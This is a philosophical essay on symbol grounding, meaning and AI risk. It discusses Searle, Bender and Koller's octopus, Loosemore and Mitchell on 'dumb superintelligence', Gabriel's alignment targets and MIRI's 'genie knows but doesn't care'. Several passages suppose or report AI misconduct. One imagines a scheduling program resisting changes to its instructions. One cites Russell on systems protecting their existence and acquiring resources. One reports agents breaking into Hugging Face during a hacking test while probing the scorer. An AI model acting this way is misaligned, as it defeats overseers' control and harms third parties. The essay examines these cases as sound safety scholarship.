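There is evidence that vision models and language models share structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched the internal representations of the two kinds of model without telling the program which images went with which words. (The "alignment" in the title is between sets of vectors and has nothing to do with values.) With ten categories, where they could check every possible matching, up to 100 per cent of the matches were right. A version designed to scale up classified 51.1 per cent of images correctly on a standard test where guessing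 would get 10 per cent. But Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a mapping between two structures is easy to find, so a match can't establish reference without causes and history. Søgaard himself calls what the match provides "weak" referential semantics, because it relates words to some representation of the world. Ramidi and Scharp also warn against concluding that the shared structure is a deep feature of reality. The representations might agree because all the data come from human beings living on Earth.

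Søgaard objects to the view that chatbots refer to things but other language models do not. A model might go through training on human feedback without changing, perhaps because it was already as good as it could be. The view implies that this model would refer to things while an identical copy without the training would not, which Søgaard finds absurd. Anyone who thinks that content depends on history will be less troubled, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is also identical to a real one, but its origin makes it a forgery.

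Others doubt that language models have achieved this. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words can have many interpretations and only a speaker's intentions settle which is correct. It concludes that models' outputs have no meaning because models lack the necessary attitudes. On this view, speaker meaning is a condition of semantic meaning.

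A recent proposal replaces the yes-or-no question with an audit. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, ask evaluators to state in advance the setting, the type of meaning, the disturbances a system should withstand and the range of cases it will face. They then apply five criteria, which they illustrate with a robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl":

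- **Authenticity:** the links between words and meanings operate inside the robot, and on the stronger version the robot also learned them.
- **Preservation:** "red", "mug" and the other single words keep their intended meanings.
- **Faithfulness:** the robot's interpretation of the whole command matches the speaker's, and its internal states took the form they did because they led to success at tasks like this one.
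- **Robustness:** a typing error or a change of lighting makes only a small difference.
- **Compositionality:** a robot that knows "left of" and "behind" can handle a new sentence that uses them.

By these standards, Quigley and Maynard find that language models match human meanings well on linguistic tasks and withstand some disturbance, but lack a history of success at tasks in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that rewards for true statements supply such a history, so part of the disagreement is about whether making true statements about mugs counts as a task in the world or whether the system has to pick up a mug. An audit can at least show which part of "grounded" is in dispute, but none of its five criteria concerns whether anything matters to the system.

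### A robot on a children's ward

Suppose a hospital robot that delivers linen on a children's ward has been trained to apply "child" to children and "medicine" to medicines. It labels them correctly in poor light and on wards it has never visited, and it can describe new scenes, such as a child behind a medicine trolley. It would pass Harnad's behavioural test for these two words. Its training rewarded correct labels, so it also has the causal links and the history that Coelho Mollo and Millière require. Apart from labelling things correctly, its only functional goal is to deliver the linen on time. A bottle of tablets rolls under a bed, and a three-year-old crawls after it. The robot records "child reaching for medicine", which is true, and steers round them.

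Someone who expected the robot to help may have been relying on an argument like this:

1. The robot's symbol "child" is about children.
2. Whatever a system's symbols are about matters to the system.
3. So children matter to the robot.

The second premise is a linking premise, and the robot is a counterexample to it. The makers could install the same recognition software in a robot that calls a nurse, or in one that pushes the bottle closer to the child. All of these robots would identify the child equally well.

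Someone might object that the robot doesn't fully grasp "medicine", because it knows only what medicines look like, not that they are for treating the sick. Its makers could add that information, along with the doses that are dangerous for a small child. This would make the robot more useful to a hospital, but a poisoner needs the same information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière come close to explaining the gap when they discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. They note that a factual statement is supposed to fit the world, while a goal is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. The linen robot was trained to meet a standard of the factual kind, which requires its label to fit the child. The robot can meet that standard perfectly while the child swallows the tablets.

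This gap is easier to miss in chatbots because the same training often covers both grounding and conduct. Raters who rank answers for truthfulness usually rank them for harmlessness too, so the models with the best claim to be grounded have also been trained in how to behave. Grounding is therefore a fair sign of better conduct in the chatbots companies now sell, but only because the companies chose both criteria. A developer could reward accuracy alone. Rewarding convincing lies would also produce a model whose success depended on the facts, because the model would have to keep track of what is true to avoid saying it.

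### Whether an ungrounded system can be aligned

Suppose the makers now give the linen robot the goal of keeping medicine away from children, but its symbol "child" responds to anyone shorter than 1.4 metres. It takes heart tablets from a short grandmother and lets a tall eleven-year-old keep a packet of sleeping pills. Words for values can go wrong in the same way. If a system's symbol "pain" responds to the scores that patients tick on a form, the system can reduce "pain" by persuading them to tick lower numbers. The claim that alignment needs grounding is right in this respect, since a system that misidentifies what a value word refers to will pursue the wrong thing.

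But both systems are grounded. Their symbols are reliably linked to height and to ticks on a form, which are the wrong things. For a system that acts on such words, alignment requires that the words refer to the right things in the situations it will meet. Quigley and Maynard's criteria of faithfulness and robustness come closer to this requirement than a general finding that the system's symbols are about something.

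The stronger claim, that an ungrounded system can't be aligned at all, is false if value alignment concerns how a system acts. Like the pacemaker, a medicine cabinet that opens only when someone types a staff code can serve people without representing them. It keeps tablets away from children, and the hospital supplies the link to the world by deciding who gets a code. Harnad similarly concedes in a note that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. If symbols alone can make a machine perform as people want, he sees no reason to require that they have meaning of their own, though he expected grounding to help with robots and machine vision.

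Text can also affect the world through its readers. Even if *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* is right and a chatbot's sentence "Keep these tablets away from children" means nothing, a parent who reads it will still move the tablets. Similarly, if different histories make one of Søgaard's identical models grounded and the other not, both are still disposed to answer every request in the same way, so that kind of grounding can't make one safer to use than the other.

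The cabinet works because its designers knew in advance what could go wrong. The case for requiring more is stronger for a system that gives advice on anything, because it will meet situations that nobody listed. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila make this case in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024). They define strong alignment as requiring abilities such as understanding what people intend and reasoning about how actions cause their effects. They argue that a system needs these abilities to recognise when someone's values are at risk. Weak alignment means giving statistically satisfactory answers in common situations. As evidence that language models fell short of strong alignment, they reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot failed to recognise the threat to a human value in some of the situations put to them, and that the words closest to certain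 value words in the models' vectors differed from the words people associate with those value words.

These failures of 2024 systems can't establish a limit on language models in general. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note how much models have changed since they wrote the paper, becoming more capable and making more use of images and tools. The argument about unfamiliar situations doesn't depend on the test results, and it seems right that a system which can't tell when someone's dignity is at risk will sometimes fail to protect it. But a system that recognises such situations may still not act well, just as a confidence trickster can be very good at understanding what people intend and at producing the effects he wants, and still do harm.

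### Goals in the statement of the problem

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve*, gives a reason to doubt that engineers could give a system meaningful symbols first and choose its goals afterwards, as the robot example assumes. He is replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who held that a proper solution to the symbol grounding problem must start from a machine with no semantic resources, built in or supplied from outside. Floridi's own solution was a simple machine that, for example, follows a wall. Its internal states correspond to its actions and serve as the first meanings of its symbols, although the machine has no purpose in following the wall.

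Müller thinks Floridi faces a dilemma. If the machine has no goals, nothing it does counts as success, and its states have no more meaning than a sunflower's turning towards the sun. If it has goals, it already has something that Floridi's conditions seem to rule out. The argument assumes that using a symbol rightly or wrongly requires some standard, which Müller thinks comes from the agent's goals. He raises the same problem for robots that learn to communicate with one another. Their programmers decide what counts as success, so he asks for whom it is a success.

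This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to explain content without goals, and it fits the view that a representation can be mistaken only if it has a function. It could also change how we describe the linen robot. If the robot used "child" only to avoid collisions, and did the same for dogs and wheelchairs, its symbol would arguably mean something like "moving obstacle". It means "child" in the example because the training rewarded the robot for telling children from everything else. Any account of what the symbol is about should therefore include part of the robot's history of pursuing a goal.

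However, the goals Müller requires are functional. He says that plants have goals but no semantics, so a goal is necessary for meaning but not sufficient. His argument also does not require the goal to be kind. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) include goals in their definition of grounding. They say an agent grounds a symbol by updating its model of the world in contexts where the symbol is relevant, and the agent's goals determine what is relevant. They allow that a designer may have supplied the motivations. On this definition, a robot with no use for the difference between children and adults might not ground "child". A vending machine that sells more sweets when children pester their parents does have a use for that difference.

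Müller divides the grounding problem into an easy part, explaining and reproducing what meaning does in behaviour, and a hard part, explaining how physical things give rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding. He recommends working on the easy part. The existing answers he lists for it include one from Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, who say that present machines lack desires and have no precarious life to maintain. If they are right, a machine must have something at stake before its symbols can mean anything, whereas Müller's own argument requires only that it have a goal.

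## The argument that machines without real meaning pose no danger

Machines may understand nothing, want nothing and produce only meaningless sentences, but they can still do harm. In 2014 the philosopher John Searle, who had long held that computers understand nothing, argued that they also want nothing, so there is no need to fear that superintelligent computers (those far more capable than any human being) will decide to destroy people. Other philosophers have since argued that the sentences a language model produces are meaningless, which can also make the model seem harmless.

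### The Chinese Room

Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980, in reply to the claim that certain programs literally understood English sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a version in which a man who knows English but no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions (the program). People outside send in more symbols, which, unknown to him, are questions in Chinese. By following the instructions, he sends out symbols that correctly answer them, and so passes for a Chinese speaker without understanding a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concludes that running the program isn't enough to make it understand Chinese.

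SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university course notes, lists the premises of Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Programs are formal, meaning they handle symbols without regard to what the symbols are about. Minds have contents, and formal rules alone can't supply contents, because the same system of symbols has infinitely many possible interpretations. Critics reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either.

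The argument leaves open whether a machine could have a mind for some other reason. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes a passage in which Searle compares the brain to the heart. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, but an artificial heart does, even though it has no muscle. An artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce whatever causes consciousness in real brains, and Searle thought some quite different material might do this.

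The Chinese Room argument concerns semantic meaning and whether symbols have any content for whoever is manipulating them. It does not concern desire or danger.

### From no consciousness to no danger

Searle turned to danger in "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. One of the two books he reviewed there was *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines much more capable than people could be catastrophic for them. Searle's answer comes to this:

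1. Computers are not conscious, and running a program cannot make them so.
2. Without consciousness there are no real beliefs, desires or motivations.
3. So computers have no real motivation.
4. Without real motivation, a machine cannot set out on its own to destroy us.
5. So there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will set out to destroy us.

Searle argues that computers lack both semantic content and desires because they lack consciousness. In his reply to a letter from Floridi, whose book he had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, he says that all information depends on conscious minds. It exists either in conscious thought or, derivatively, in things like books and computers. His example in the review is a pocket calculator, whose electrical changes count as adding 2 and 2 only because a conscious being can interpret them that way. The calculator's lack of content therefore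 follows from its lack of consciousness, and so, separately, does its lack of desire. Because Searle does not infer one from the other, he is not equivocating between semantic meaning and personal significance.

Searle needs to defend the claim that consciousness is required for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support his later emphasis on consciousness. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be about as conscious as a dog and have its own desires without understanding language.

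In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine defends Searle by comparing a mouse with a laptop. A mouse can be afraid and want things, while a laptop, though built for advanced processing, apparently can't. Levine infers that consciousness is something other than advanced processing, and that the best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than the best tables and chairs. The comparison makes the first premise more plausible, but it also suggests that a machine can become very good at difficult tasks without becoming conscious, which counts against the fourth premise.

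### Harm without malice

The fourth premise has two readings. If "set out to destroy us" means acting on a conscious wish to do so, the premise is true, but the conclusion rules out only one way for machines to destroy people. If it means steering reliably towards an outcome in which people are dead, the conclusion would be reassuring, but the premise is false, because a machine can do that with only a functional goal and the ability to pursue it.

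Searle accepts that only behaviour matters when a computer flies an aeroplane, drives a car or wins at chess. But he says that if the worry is about a *maliciously motivated* superintelligence, the malice has to be real. That holds for a worry about malice itself, but most people would worry more about being killed, and a driverless car that fails to brake can kill a pedestrian without malice. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, objects that the danger of AI is in its behaviour and that Searle has things backwards when he calls behaviour irrelevant unless the inner processes are right. Searle made that remark about building an artificial brain, where it is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to questions of safety.

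Bostrom had already set aside the question of minds in two passages that Searle's review does not mention. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes both. In one, Bostrom says his definition of superintelligence is noncommittal about conscious experience. In the other, a footnote, he makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about things. He believes it could, but thinks this is irrelevant to his concerns. Floridi is closer to Searle but doesn't share his conclusion. In his letter, he flatly denies that digital systems can think or know, and says the pressing problem is what our surroundings increasingly enable them to achieve. He has ordinary technology in mind rather than superintelligence, but his position shows that someone can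 accept the third step and reject the fifth.

MIRI makes the point with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle says that Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of anything. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush her. She would want to know which positions the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at bringing them about, but she would not care whether it was literally playing chess.

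Searle has a better line of defence in the words "all by themselves". He can easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but he denies that computers could arrive at such a project on their own. Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, answers by granting Searle the Chinese Room and renaming a computer's apparent mental states. Instead of desires, it has "z-desires" (the "z" is for zombie), meaning whatever in the program produces the outward behaviour of desiring. A chess program tunes the way it scores positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to favour positions with both its rooks on the same file, though no programmer told it to. The program then puts its rooks there, even though its z-desire to do so is not a real desire.

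The chess program shows that new subgoals can arise without instructions, which Searle's defence denies, but it doesn't show that harmful ones are likely. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives two reasons to think they are. He considers a system that chooses actions by the expected value of a utility function, a rule written by people that scores outcomes. First, the rule may not match what people value, which is hard to define precisely. Second, a sufficiently capable system will protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

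Russell adds a mathematical point. If a system chooses values for *n* variables, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, but its score depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values. Those variables are usually tied to the ones that affect the score, for instance because both use up the same time or money. The hospital's scheduling program, for example, scores a week by the number of filled scanner slots, not by how much notice patients get. If phoning someone at three in the morning for a scan at four fills one more slot, the program will do it without any ill will toward the patient, because short notice doesn't lower its score.

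This also answers Levine's remark that computers would have no objection if we changed their instructions to keep ourselves in charge. On Searle's view they would certainly feel none, but a scheduling program that planned well enough could predict that new instructions would leave more slots empty and act to prevent the change. To do this, the program would need a prediction and a functional goal, both of which a table lacks, but it wouldn't need to feel resentment.

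Russell describes an ideal decision-maker with a fixed utility function, but a trained system may pursue its goals less consistently. As an example of actual harm, MIRI cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 when its defective code made millions of trades in forty-five minutes. The case shows that software can cause harm without malice. But a bug of this kind doesn't plan around the people trying to shut it down, so the case supports only part of Bostrom's argument.

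A sceptic who wants to reassure people would do better to question what machines can do. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, follow Searle in denying that language models have semantics, and add that machines will never have a will or consciousness because nobody can model these mathematically. Like Searle's third step, this does not rule out functional goals. They also argue that a machine can at best partly emulate a complex system like a human being, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. This is a claim about ability, and such a limit would be reassuring if it kept machines from planning well in the world. However, people plan harvests and flights around weather forecasts, so a partial emulation can be good enough to act on.

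### Malice, blame and responsibility

Searle's defenders can still use his first three steps. If those steps are sound, no computer is cruel or treacherous, and it makes no sense to hate one or to punish it for revenge. The absence of malice may even make a system's behaviour easier to predict. Unlike a person who hates his neighbour, a system that is indifferent to people doesn't look for ways to hurt them, and harms them only when this serves its goal or happens as a side effect. But this is limited comfort, because Searle's own killer robots have no malice either, and their goal is to harm people.

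Searle's view also bears on who is to blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally count as a war crime. He considers, among others, the people who designed or programmed the weapon and the officer who ordered its use. A follower of Searle can say that the weapon itself can't be responsible, since it has no motives to judge, and that "the system decided" is no excuse for its manufacturer. This seems an advantage of taking the lack of motivation seriously. But ruling out the machine doesn't establish that some person is guilty. The programmers may have taken every reasonable care and still failed to foresee what the weapon would do, in which case perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths.

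Whether machines are conscious also matters for how people should treat them. MIRI accepts this, but says that asking whether Deep Blue enjoys winning, out of concern for Deep Blue, is different from asking whether a person is likely to beat it.

### The octopus

For language models, the best-known successor to the man in the room is the octopus in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't observe the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in place of her friend. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because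 it doesn't know what she is talking about.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them, and they argue that nothing can learn this relation from the form of language alone. The octopus resembles Searle's man in this respect, but the man's answers are always correct, whereas the octopus fails when the islander most needs it. If language models are like the octopus, they are dangerous to rely on *because* they don't understand, which is nearly the reverse of Searle's conclusion. Language models now give sensible advice on bears and sticks, since people have written a great deal about both, but they may still fail in situations that the training text covers badly.

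In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus cuts the cable because it is lonely. Something therefore matters to the octopus, but its messages still don't mean what the islander takes them to mean. So Bender and Koller's argument against semantic meaning in language models doesn't depend on whether the models care about anything.

### Meaningless outputs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a similar conclusion from two premises: a sentence has a literal meaning only if someone produces it with the right intentions, and language models can't have those intentions. To support the first premise, they describe a woman called Sita who sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye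 expect most people to judge her statement false, which would mean that her intention, not her hearers' natural interpretation, determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to every word, since any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. Even within English, "boot" may refer to a shoe or to part of a car, depending on which variety the speaker intends to use.

The second premise requires only implicit intentions, which for Hattiangadi and Schoubye means that an internal representation is connected to behaviour in the right way. For example, Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat", even if she never thought about the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even implicit intentions, because training concerns only which tokens follow which, and many tokens are not words. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector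 whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. That is true only of the initial vector. As the model processes a sentence, it adjusts each vector based on the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with a different vector when it appears near "cave" than when it appears near "wicket". This removes one reason for denying that the model has intentions, though it doesn't prove that it has them.

This argument does not depend on personal significance. A speaker need not care about bats to have the implicit intention, because implicit intentions depend on what explains the speaker's words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that if models have any implicit intentions, those are intentions to predict tokens. This comes close to granting that models have a narrow functional goal.

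If the outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare them to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by can't help reading the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she supplies through this pretence "ersatz meaning". When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers with a sentence containing the word "bats", he assumes that the word refers to the animals, because only then would the answer be relevant and informative. He may learn something true this way.

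A reader who gives meaning to a model's output may be harmed by it, for instance by sending his savings in reply to a model's letter that appears to come from his bank. In The Hedgehog Review (2014), Ned O'Gorman gave a related reason for not finding Searle's review reassuring: people already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires, which he considered a greater danger than a future with truly intelligent machines. Some outputs can have effects without a reader. When developers let a language model run commands on a computer, a command to delete a folder deletes it whether or not the model or anyone else gives the command a meaning.

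One of the paper's own arguments gives reason to doubt that a lack of meaning makes a model safe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. They say that if the community's text had the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They use this to show that a model's outputs don't respond to meaning. But if a model would produce the same outputs whatever the words meant, their lack of meaning can't keep it from producing dangerous ones.

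### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can take actions on computers) broke into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. In August, the evaluation organisation METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

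"Motivated" can refer here to a functional goal. Investigators can ask whether the agents' actions were directed at learning how the scorer works or at obtaining the answers, much as an observer can establish that a chess program aims for checkmate. METR's finding could be correct even if nothing mattered to any of the agents. Even if an agent wrote that it was desperate to know its score, this would be weak evidence of desperation, since models learn to write from people who say such things.

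The incident presents a dilemma for Searle's argument. If the agents were not conscious, machines without real motivation attacked a company without authorisation, which is a small-scale counterexample to the fourth premise in the only sense that matters for safety. If they were conscious, the first premise is false.

The incident falls well short of what Bostrom fears. Even in the functional sense of "wanting", wanting to know how a test works is different from wanting to hurt Hugging Face, let alone everyone. The agents also didn't start hacking unprompted, because OpenAI had given them a hacking test. A defender of Searle can reasonably say that there was no malice and that any blame belongs to the people who built the agents and ran the test, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in.

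## The argument that a machine which understands us will do what we want

Searle thought people need not fear superintelligent machines because such machines would have no minds. Other critics of the warnings about AI assume nearly the opposite, that a machine far cleverer than people would understand what people mean by their instructions. They conclude that it would not make the disastrous mistakes the warnings describe. But "what people mean" can refer to what they say, what they intend or what they care about, and a machine might understand all of these without acting on any of them.

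### Too confused to be dangerous

Many of the warnings have the same plot. In an example the psychologist Gary Marcus gave in The New Yorker in 2012, people program an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore answered such stories by arguing that a machine which couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be just as confused about everything else, including which end of a weapon to point at its enemies, so it would never have become powerful.

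Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned this into an argument that the machine would be inconsistent, whether or not it shared human morals. Any machine that clever would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short when it runs out of time or memory. If its programmers told it that they never intended the drip, and that a design error had probably led it astray, a machine that weighs evidence should take this seriously. But the scenario requires it to reply "I don't care." Loosemore thinks it could say this only if it treated all its conclusions as beyond doubt. He calls that assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and argues that no coherent system could combine it with the knowledge that it makes mistakes.

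He also thinks the stories assume a particular design, in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and maximises a score attached to a stated goal. He prefers "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Such a system's goals would be spread over all the constraints, so one badly worded statement couldn't ruin them. He counts the world's roughly seven billion people as swarm systems, and says nobody has built a logical system with human-level intelligence.

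The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar charge in June 2023 in a public Munk Debate on whether AI threatens human existence. Her example was a machine that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate people because they are the source of carbon emissions. Seth Herd (2023), in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, quotes her as saying it is a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects and still lack any common-sense understanding of them, such as why they asked it to fix the climate. She called this "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a name Herd traces to Loosemore.

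That reply shows only that the machine would know why people made the request. Elsewhere, Mitchell (2019) goes further, writing that a generally intelligent machine's pursuit of its objectives would be "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that general intelligence requires. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she adds that human intelligence is deeply connected with people's goals, values, sense of self and culture. She finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to support the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals of its own until people insert some. Mitchell has therefore given reasons for a premise linking understanding to caring, and hasn't simply confused the two. She rejects what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

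However, even if general intelligence requires values, those values need not be kind. A blackmailer's intelligence and values are as closely connected as anyone else's, and he may understand his victims very well. Mitchell expects a machine's goals to develop through a social and cultural upbringing like ours. But a comment on *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* points out that a person can discover that his parents wanted him to have a different desire and still keep his own.

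That post is about an earlier debate between Mitchell and Stuart Russell. It suggests that they meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to influence the future in the service of many different goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful or benevolent. The substitution test works here too. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would not be intelligent in Mitchell's sense, but it would still be just as powerful.

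Loosemore has faced the objection that he, too, merely redefines "superintelligence" as something smart enough not to do things like the dopamine drip. He replies that the objection fails if there are substantive grounds for distinguishing two kinds of system. He has such grounds, since a machine that could never correct its own errors would be bad at most tasks. But those grounds apply only if the dopamine drip is an error by the machine's own standards.

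### From what I said to what I care about

Mitchell learned to program on a computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When one of her commands produced an error, she could type DWIM and the machine would try to work out what she had meant. It was surprisingly good at this. She presents AI alignment as a modern version of the same problem. People give machines ambiguous or mistaken instructions, and want the machines to follow the intended meaning rather than the literal words.

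A programmer who writes a faulty command was usually trying to do just one thing, but in ordinary life "That's not what I meant!" can be a complaint about several different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes the things an AI system might align with, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists six of them. Suppose the patient waiting for her scan tells an assistant program, "Keep my phone quiet until the scan."

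| The assistant aligns with | It does | In this case it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Silences everything, including her alarm on Thursday morning and a call from the hospital to move the scan |
| Expressed intentions | What she intends it to do | Silences friends who ask how she is, but lets the alarm and the hospital through |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Also lets through alerts from a cancer forum, because she opens them at two every morning |
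| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Lets her sister through, because the sister is offering a lift to the hospital |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Blocks the forum so that she sleeps, even if she would still choose to read it after thinking it over |
| Values | What moral principles require | Refuses to tell her sister that the phone is broken, although that would stop the calls |

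Only her instructions and intentions concern what she meant by the sentence. If an assistant followed the instruction literally, she would get what she asked for but not what she meant, like King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Gabriel's other example is the computer game CoastRunners, in which a program trained to maximise its score went in circles and never finished the race. He says that to find the intention behind an instruction, an AI system may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. It may also need to know something about what matters to people. The word "quiet" doesn't include an exception for the hospital. The assistant has to realise that the patient wants to be left alone because she is frightened of the scan, not because she wants to miss it. So even speaker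 meaning can depend on personal significance.

An assistant that acts on her preferences is no longer interpreting her sentence. She didn't mean the forum alerts, and she could fairly say so even though she reads them every night. It's also unclear what preference her reading reveals. Gabriel cites a result by Andrew Ng and Russell that many different sets of goals make the same behaviour optimal. She might open the forum at two in the morning because she wants information, or out of a habit she hates. Gabriel adds that people prefer some things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and may come to want less because they have never had much.

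Each later target avoids some of these problems but has its own. Informed preferences exclude choices based on ignorance, but on David Hume's view a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly and still want to harm himself. Targeting the patient's interests deals with self-harm, but even if something is good for her, it doesn't follow that the assistant should impose it on her. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, reports that Gabriel considers values the best target now available, though which values to choose and who should choose them remain difficult questions.

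Personal significance doesn't match any one of these targets. The scan matters to the patient, which helps explain what she intended. But sleep would be good for her even if she had stopped caring about her health, and lying to her sister could be wrong even if neither of them minded.

The argument from understanding can now be set out in steps:

1. A superintelligent machine would understand what people mean.
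2. What people mean is what they want.
3. A machine that understands what people want will do it.
4. So a superintelligent machine would do what people want.

If "mean" covers what people say and intend, the claim that the machine would understand it is plausible, but what people mean is then often not what they want, and still less often what is good for them. Changing "mean" to "care about" brings meaning and wanting closer together, though the machine then needs to know what matters to each person. The step from understanding to doing is a bigger problem, and no choice of sense helps with it. Gabriel defines every target by what the agent *does*. A machine could fill in the whole table correctly for this patient and use the knowledge to sell her a miracle cure at two in the morning. (Some philosophers hold that nobody fully understands "good" without being moved by it, which would support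 the step for that word.)

### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered Loosemore in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In its opening story, someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The summoner reasons that a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and that it had no reason to hate him. He has missed the possibility that it understood him perfectly and didn't care what he meant.

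The genie in the title "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" pursues exactly the utility function that its programmers wrote, but doesn't care what they had in mind when they wrote it. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, warns that the title is easy to misread as describing a rebellious servant who hears an order and ignores it.

An older example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, shows how a clever machine could have such a crude goal. Developers train a small neural network to recognise smiling human faces, then build a superintelligence that maximises the network's score. The machine fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard objected that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy would be able to tell a smiley face from a human one. The machine as a whole could do so easily, but it acts on the score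 of the small network, which can't.

Loosemore's programmers face a similar problem when they tell the machine that they never intended the drip. If the machine's goal is to make people happy in the ordinary sense, their complaint is evidence that it has made a mistake, and Loosemore is right that a clever machine would listen. If its goal is to produce a certain pattern of brain chemistry, the drip is not a mistake, and the machine learns from the complaint only that the programmers are unhappy with the goal they gave it. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* makes much the same point, that a machine could be humble about its logic without treating its goal as mistaken. This removes the contradiction that Loosemore's argument depends on.

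His criticism of how others tell the story is stronger. He quotes a MIRI publication in which Luke Muehlhauser imagines a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that decides to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. If the design had succeeded, putting people in jars would be a terrible mistake by the machine's own standards. The story makes sense only if the designers failed, perhaps without noticing.

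Loosemore suggests adding code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended, and checks with them. Yudkowsky had raised the same idea and worried that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would do that before asking them, if asking is part of its instructions. A check that worked as intended would prevent this, but someone has to specify what counts as asking, whose answer counts, and what the machine may do to influence that answer. Herd writes in a footnote that "do what I mean" isn't automatic, but that it isn't particularly implausible that people could program a machine to infer their intentions and check with them when it is likely to violate those intentions.

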